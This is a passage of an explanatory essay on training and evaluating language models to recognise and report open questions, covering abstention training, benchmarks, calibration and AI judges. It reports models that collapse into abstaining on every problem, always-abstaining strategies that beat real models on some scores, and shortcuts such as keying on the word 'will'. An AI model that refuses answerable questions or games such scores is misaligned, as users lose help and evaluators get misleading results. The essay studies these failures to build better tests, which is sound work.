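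Standard training methods often failed to teach the rule. In a maze game, a small neural network could head for the goal or retreat to an easily reached safe square. The network stopped retreating when the reward for it was 0.1, and always retreated when the reward was 0.3 or more. A small language model trained this way on maths ended up abstaining on every training problem. These methods work by comparing outcomes, and a model that almost always abstains produces hardly any successes to compare.

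The paper's remedy, called GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model that never succeeds therefore scores very badly no matter how safely it behaves, so training keeps pushing it to try.

The team trained Qwen3-4B to be more or less cautious depending on a sentence in the prompt. On AIME, an American maths competition, the most cautious instruction cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have abstained on nearly three-quarters of the problems. Its average F1 score on AbstentionBench rose from 0.472 with a bold instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. A standard version of the same model scored 0.590.

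The team acknowledges that the trained model also abstains on answerable questions that are too hard for it. This is right for their purpose, but it means the model answers "I don't know" to both an unsolved conjecture and a difficult competition problem. If a developer added "nobody knows yet" as another fallback, the model might also learn to use only the fallback that earned points more easily.

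### 540 examples about dice and coins

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* trained a small model to decline questions whose answers nobody can predict, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. It first tested twelve leading models as analysts advising a client. They made a prediction 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% of the time when they also saw a panel of market indicators. In a related experiment, a panel of invented figures had almost the same effect as a real one. A page of impressive citations about an open question may well affect an assistant in the same way.

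When the models were told to classify the question before acting, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time, and then made a prediction in only 0.4% of those cases. The instruction cut predictions overall from 54.0% to 10.2%, so a developer may get much of the benefit without any training.

The study trained Qwen2.5-3B on 540 synthetic cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable cases included a detailed but useless panel of figures. Matched cases included a panel that did contain the answer, so the model couldn't succeed by declining to answer whenever a panel appeared.

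After training, the model made no predictions on the 40 share-price cases. It also learned to decline questions about cryptocurrency, sport and the weather, though less reliably in some training runs. It still answered 99 to 100% of answerable questions. It passed the study's test with the alarm and the covered die, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse questions in the future tense.

Models often lost the skill when the prompt demanded a rigid format. The skill score is the percentage of unpredictable questions declined minus the percentage of answerable ones declined, so 100 is perfect and 0 means no discrimination. The model from one training run scored 96 to 100 on the three new subjects when it had room to reason. When the prompt asked for only a decision and a probability, it wrote no reasoning and scored 0 on all three. The model from another run still scored 83 to 100 in the rigid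 format. The failing models mostly asked for a web search, which couldn't reveal the future, but one model trained on a slightly smaller set made a prediction on all 48 of the cryptocurrency and weather questions.

Accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 89–99% to 46–78%. The rigid and relaxed prompts came with partly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole drop. The result still supports letting an assistant reason before it fills in a status field for other software.

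The result may not carry over to open questions in law or science. Unlike a question about a covered die, whose wording shows that nobody can see the die, the business owner's question doesn't show whether a court ruled on business AI accounts last week.

### What to reward when there is no answer

These methods reward a model for matching an answer key, noticing a flaw that the designers planted, or declining a question that is unpredictable by design. A real open question has no answer key or planted flaw, and nobody designed it to be unpredictable. There are two plausible ways round this problem, but none of the studies above tried either on open questions.

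A developer could reward a model for correctly stating a question's status instead of for answering it. Nobody can mark an answer to an open question, but people can often establish whether the question was open on a given date. Each training example would need a question, a date, search results from before that date, and the status. Without the search results, the model would have to memorise which questions are open, and what it memorised could go out of date. For example, VP versus VNP was open until November 23, 2026.

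Each open question should be paired with a similar settled one, or the model may learn that certain subjects are always open. The question about privilege under a business AI contract could be paired with the one Rakoff decided about Heppner's own chats. The study of dice and coins used matched cases for a similar reason.

Taranukhin and Shwartz's estimate for legal prompts works out at 30 to 60 minutes of expert time each, so labelling 5,000 of them, the size of the maths training set above, would take 2,500 to 5,000 hours. Some labels would be wrong. If a developer had copied them from the Erdős Problems site, a model that found the 1961 remark answering Problem 1043 would have lost points for a correct answer. When a model gives an answer to a question labelled as open, a person should check it before the program scores it.

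The most capable models may need little training to identify open questions. GPT-6-Astra classified nearly all of Zyskind's open questions correctly, but its ordinary answers seldom presented them as open. Rewarding correct yes-or-no labels would not fix this. The developer would need to score the ordinary answers, for example by having another model check whether they present the question as open.

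The other approach uses questions that have since been resolved. For example, on September 28, 2026, the Third Circuit had not yet ruled on Ross Intelligence's appeal. A developer could give a model only the material available that day and ask how the case stood. Grading the answer against the eventual ruling would be a mistake, because the model would get full marks for stating as fact that Ross had lost, which no one outside the court could have known until the next day.

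Scoring the status and the estimate separately would be better. The status on September 28 was "not yet decided". The developer could score the estimate with Guo and colleagues' formula. A model that gave Ross a 70% chance of losing would have scored 2 × 0.7 − 0.7² = 0.91 when the ruling went against Ross. If Ross had won, it would have scored −0.7² = −0.49.

The share-price study compared models' predictions with actual prices on dates after their training cutoffs. The models' average squared error was 0.281, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by saying 50% every time, although their averages made them look well calibrated: they gave a 49.1% chance of a rise on average, and prices rose 50.6% of the time. The models tended to bet on recent trends continuing, so they might have done better in another period, but 40 cases are too few to tell.

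Law provides few outcomes against which to check a model's forecasts. Even with 100 independent rulings, each forecast at 70%, the share that came true would typically differ from 70% by about 5 percentage points through chance alone. The questions that courts resolve also aren't a representative sample, because some lawsuits end without a ruling on the legal point, as *Bartz* did when Anthropic settled. Mathematics provides far more outcomes, including the 147 conjectures that models settled in *OEIS Open*, but practice at assessing conjectures may not help a model predict court rulings.

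Practice questions also run out as models are updated. A model trained on text from October 2026 can't practise on the Ross appeal, because it may have learned from that text who won.

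## Testing the behaviour

A sound test needs three kinds of question: some the model should answer, some where it should say "I don't know", and some where it should say "nobody knows yet". It should also score the last two replies separately, which AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al.) does not do. Many tests also lack settled questions that are too obscure for the model to answer. Without them, a model that calls everything it doesn't know "open" will look as if it can recognise open questions.

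### A test with 300 questions

Suppose a developer collects 100 open questions, 100 settled but obscure ones, and 100 settled and easy ones, then gives them to four models. All four know the answers to the easy questions and to 40 of the obscure ones. They differ only in how they reply:

- One says "nobody knows" whenever it is unsure.
- One always answers, and makes something up if it has to.
- One always says "I don't know", even to the easy questions.
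- A careful model answers what it knows. It calls 90 of the open questions open, wrongly calls five of the obscure ones open, and says "I don't know" to the other 65.

| Measure | "Nobody knows" when unsure | Always answers | Always declines | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled questions answered correctly | 70% | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Wrong or invented answers, out of all 300 | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
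| Average score with a penalty for wrong answers | +0.12 | −0.28 | 0 | +0.12 |
| Open questions on which the model abstained | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| F1 for abstaining on open questions | 77% | 0% | 50% | 77% |
| Open questions called open | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Obscure settled questions called open | 60% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Difference between the last two rows | 40 | 0 | 0 | 85 |

A model that always answers gets as many questions right as a careful one, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't distinguish them. A model that always declines never gives a wrong answer and abstains on every open question. As *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains, an abstention counts as an error in an accuracy score but as a success in a count of wrong answers. Neither measure can fairly compare models that answer different shares of the questions.

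The penalty score comes from *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). With a confidence threshold t, it is

((1 − t) × correct answers − t × wrong answers) / number of questions

The score in the table uses a threshold of 0.75. It detects the two extreme strategies, since always declining scores zero and always answering scores below zero. But it doesn't detect a model that answers "nobody knows" whenever it is unsure. That model ties with the careful model on the first five measures and beats it on the sixth. Only the obscure questions reveal the problem, because the model wrongly labels 60 of them as having no answer. If the developer had used only easy questions for comparison, this model would have had a perfect difference of 100.

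The difference in the last row isn't enough by itself either. A model could recognise 90 open questions and invent answers to all 60 obscure questions whose answers it doesn't know. Its difference would be 90, higher than the careful model's. So the developer should report the difference together with the rates of correct and wrong answers. With only 100 questions of each kind, chance could move the careful model's 85 by about 7 points in either direction.

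Developers should work out what such strategies would score before testing any model. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* set a target of 42 in advance for the model it trained on dice and coins. A model that declined everything would have scored 50 on the final set, because three-quarters of its questions were unpredictable. In the sets on cryptocurrency, sport and the weather, the word "will" appeared in every unpredictable question and in none of the answerable ones, so a model could have got a perfect score by looking for that word. The developer of the 300-question test should therefore word the open and obscure questions in the same way, for example by having both ask whether a court has ruled on some point.

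In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, models were about equally accurate whether they could decline to answer with a general "I don't know" or had to name the source of their uncertainty.

### The Arctic benchmark

The Arctic benchmark of Wilcox and colleagues presents each of its 194 questions with and without the correct answer among the options, to control for a model's general habit of abstaining. Eight models answered each version three times, for a total of 9,312 responses.

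The next table gives their results and adds a row, calculated from the benchmark's formulas, for a hypothetical model that always abstains. "Overall accuracy" is the share of responses that were correct answers, or abstentions when no correct answer was available.

| Model | Abstained, correct answer present | Abstained, correct answer absent | Change (points) | Overall accuracy | Abstention F1 |
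|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 | 0.541 | 0.618 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 | 0.458 | 0.465 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | +6.2 | 0.438 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 | 0.329 | 0.134 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | +2.6 | 0.326 | 0.113 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 | 0.408 | 0.464 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | +1.9 | 0.298 | 0.029 |
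| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 | 0.266 | 0.021 |
| Always abstains | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

The imaginary model, which does not read the questions, scores higher than seven of the eight real models on overall accuracy and higher than all eight on F1. Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 have almost the same F1, but removing the correct answer changed Fable's behaviour about four times as much as Sonnet's. The change between the two versions is therefore the most informative column, and it is small for every model.

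Language models wrote and checked the questions using the full texts of Arctic research papers, and no expert reviewed a sample. Some of the "correct" answers may therefore be wrong, which would shrink the change. The source paper answers both versions of each question, so none of the questions is open. The pairing would still work for open questions if one version covered an undecided point and the other covered a similar point that a court has decided.

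### Where the labels come from

To build the 300-question test, the developer needs to establish that the 100 open questions are in fact open. One way is to ask a panel of experts, who can tell whether an old ruling covers a new case, but such experts are scarce. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which compares models with people at judging whether AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act, notes that very few people have the expertise, time and willingness to do this work. The panel may also disagree about whether a question is open, so the developer should keep the individual votes, since a majority label would hide the disagreement.

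Comparing two regulators' published rules is easier than checking whether any authority has decided a point. *RegDivergence-101* (2026) contains 101 pairs of positions from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency. In 21 pairs, one agency regulates something on which the other is silent. The best of four methods, a small Claude model, had an F1 of 0.80 at finding the FDA's silences and 0.74 at finding the European agency's. The second score is based on eight pairs and has an uncertainty range of 0.43 to 0.95. This only partly tests whether a method can identify open regulatory questions, because an agency's silence may mean either that the question is open or that an older, general rule applies.

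A dated search can supply labels with less work. Zyskind used both peer review and searches to establish that research questions were new. Some collections of open problems repeat a source's claim that a problem is open, while others have a second reviewer try to refute it. All of these methods will label some settled questions as open. If each "open" label is 95% likely to be right, about five of the developer's 100 open questions have answers, so a person should check the assistant's definite answers in testing, as in training.

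### Calibration to judges' votes

*Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) uses public votes from the European Court of Human Rights to test whether a model is unsure when expert judges disagree. The dataset has about 11,000 cases and 17,604 decisions on whether a country violated a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Judges split on only about 7% of these decisions.

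They measured calibration to human disagreement as

DistCE = ½ × (|q₁ − p₁| + |q₂ − p₂|)

where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of judges voting for and against a violation, and p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities. If six of seven judges find a violation, q₁ is 0.857. A model that gives a violation a probability of 0.99 scores 0.133, and one that gives it 0.60 scores 0.257. Lower is better.

The model was LegalBERT, a small text classifier much older in design than today's assistants. It scored 0.25 on unanimous decisions and 0.41 on split ones, where lower is better. Training it on the judges' vote shares instead of only the outcome hardly helped (0.25 and 0.41 again). Temperature scaling, which pulls all the probabilities towards 50%, improved the score on split decisions to 0.28 but worsened it on unanimous ones to 0.37.

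Xu and colleagues rightly didn't count this as success. A model that output 50% every time would score at most 0.36 on any split vote among seven judges, better than LegalBERT's average, and would score 0.50 on every unanimous vote. Temperature scaling did improve ordinary calibration, cutting the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 24 points to 3. A model's confidence can thus closely match how often it is right and still be a poor guide to when judges will disagree.

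Split votes also don't reliably indicate which questions were open. Seven judges may agree on a point no court has decided before, or disagree about how an established rule applies to unusual facts. Xu and colleagues expected more disagreement in the court's "key cases", which often raise new legal issues, but found slightly less. That may be partly because the court chooses its key cases after deciding them and prefers those the judges agreed on.

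### Questions that closed after the cutoff

A later ruling is good evidence that the court had not decided the point earlier. As in training, the developer has to keep the outcome from the model.

Telling a model to ignore a question's outcome isn't enough. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) has models predict how a US Supreme Court justice would answer a legal question, and its prompt tells them not to use information from the actual opinion. A model that learned the result in training may still be influenced by it. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of forecasts on prediction markets, cites earlier work showing that telling models to forget later events doesn't reproduce real ignorance. It therefore separates events by whether they came before or after each model's training cutoff. A developer also has to block search results from after the decision, including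 older pages updated since then.

The case file can also reveal the result. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) points out that many earlier studies predicted rulings from the court's own opinion or its account of the facts, which litigants don't have when deciding whether to settle. It forecasts the outcomes of ordinary civil lawsuits from documents filed while each case was pending, and tests the forecasts on later cases. This is much closer to a client's position. But a lawsuit may be decided by disputed facts or a missed deadline, so predicting who wins doesn't show that a model can recognise an unsettled point of law.

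A forecasting exercise in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) includes "not yet decided" as a possible result. On September 24, 2026, the paper's system forecast what the FDA would have announced about the drug zilurgisertib by the following night, a day before the agency's target date. The options were approval, a rejection letter, an extension of the review, or no announcement. The system's four searches produced estimates of 53% to 60% for approval. It then separately estimated the chance that each decision would be public in time, using 93% for an approval because all six comparable approvals had been public by the same point. An assistant could likewise estimate how a court will rule separately from whether it will rule before a client must act.

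### Testing models against their developers' rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audits whether AI models follow developers' rules, including OpenAI's instruction to express uncertainty. It covers 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from Google's rules for Sparrow, an early chatbot. GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts for each statement, and the team kept 20 for each, 2,360 in all. Sixteen models from six developers answered the prompts, and three models judged whether each answer followed the rule.

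By the three judges' average verdict, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64% of the time. For GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's rules, the paper gives both 74% and 79%. The team chose the test prompts to cover a range of good and bad answers, so these averages over all the prompts don't show how often the models break rules in everyday use.

A high score on the rule about uncertainty would be weak evidence that a model handles open questions well. The rule's examples include a geometry problem, a code that a computer can calculate exactly, and a poem with a strict syllable count, all of which test the model's own limits. GPT-4.1 wrote the test prompts with the rule as its guide, so few of them are likely to concern undecided points of law or science.

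OpenAI has since published its own test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) uses 596 prompts to cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec, each with a short note on what counts as following the clause. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. With fewer than three prompts per clause, the test can't measure any one clause well, and Guo and Wolfe describe it as "low-resolution".

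In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan proposes that developers report results separately for each behaviour, such as "Express uncertainty". He warns that the difference between 95% and 98% adherence may be hard to interpret, and that pressure to publish good scores could lead developers to write vaguer rules. Separate rates for how often an assistant calls a settled question open and how often it invents an answer to an open one would be easier to interpret than a single adherence score.

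### Errors by AI judges

All of these tests that grade ordinary written answers rely on AI judges, because people take too long to read thousands of replies. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If the judge for the 300-question test were right 88% of the time about whether a reply calls the question open, the careful model's difference would fall from 85 to about 65. The difference for the model that says "nobody knows" whenever it is unsure would fall from 40 to about 30. The careful model would still have the larger difference, but its lead would shrink by about a quarter.

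AI judges can make one kind of error more often than another. In a test on legal questions, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found 88.3% agreement between an AI judge and people. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, sometimes because the answer was accurate but less specific than the reference answer. A judge with this tendency could mark down "no court has decided this" for lacking a conclusion.

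A judge can also follow the wording of a rule too closely. In one SpecEval prompt, a user waiting for an ambulance says their friend is unconscious beside a pool. Three models explained how to perform CPR, and all the judges marked them as breaking the rule on preventing imminent harm, because that rule calls for a disclaimer and generic advice. A judge grading expressions of uncertainty might similarly prefer a page of caveats to a plain statement of what is and isn't known.

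People aren't a perfect standard either. Ahmed and colleagues had three people label 60 answers and measured the agreement between each pair with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The three pairs scored 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. Kappa tends to be low when most answers deserve the same label, as they did here, but the result suggests that the rules left a lot to interpretation.

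Narrow instructions help a judge grade replies reliably. Goloburda and colleagues gave their judge exact definitions of a correct answer, a refusal and a request for clarification, and it agreed with a person 98% to 100% of the time. A judge for open questions could check separately whether the reply says that nobody has settled the matter, whether it gives a date, and whether it later contradicts itself. Some replies will still be borderline, such as one that calls a question "largely settled". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that forcing a judge to choose a category in such cases hides the uncertainty, so the developer should let the judge answer "unclear" and have a person read those replies.

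### Leaked questions and expired labels

Once a developer publishes a test, its questions can end up in the training data of later models. Famous open questions, such as whether extraterrestrial life exists, are already there. A model that has memorised the test questions may keep replying "nobody knows" after somebody finds the answer. Keeping most of the questions private and writing new ones for each round would reduce the problem. The developer could also compare scores on famous and obscure open questions, since a large gap would suggest that the model is relying on memory.

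Benchmark labels can go out of date even if nobody leaks them. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked questions whose answers can change in five popular benchmarks. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions were out of date. SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions are a standard source for tests of abstention, still listed China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. On 17% to 24% of the changeable questions, GPT-4o mini gave a current answer that the benchmark marked wrong. These figures are approximate because the search system that supplied the current answers was right only about 90% of the time.

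Outdated labels in a test of open questions can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 10 of 100 open questions are resolved in the year after the developer labels them. A careful model that keeps up with the news answers those 10 and calls 81 of the other 90 open. An equally careful model with an old cutoff and no search tool calls 90 of the 100 open. Under the old labels, the outdated model scores 90% and the up-to-date model 81%. To prevent this, the developer should store a date and a source with every label and recheck the open questions just before each round of testing.

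### What no published test covers

Zyskind's test comes closest to testing the full behaviour, but it covers only research questions. No published test appears to do the same for law or regulation by mixing undecided points with settled ones that the model can't answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz's grading scheme could score such answers, but someone still has to collect the questions.

Published tests also check only whether an answer admits uncertainty or gives the right status. They don't check whether the assistant gives the date of its search, names the courts or databases it covered, identifies who could settle the question, or suggests what to do in the meantime. An assistant could get full marks for telling the New York company that its question is open, even if it misreported *Kadrey* as a general victory for developers.

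No test seems to ask the same question before and after an authority resolves it. The Ross appeal, on which the Third Circuit ruled on September 29, 2026, would make a good test case. A developer could ask whether any US appeals court had ruled on fair use in AI training, first giving the assistant sources up to September 28, then adding those from the next two days. The right answer changes from no to yes. If the developer also asked both times whether training a chatbot is fair use in New York, the assistant should report the new ruling the second time but still call that question open.
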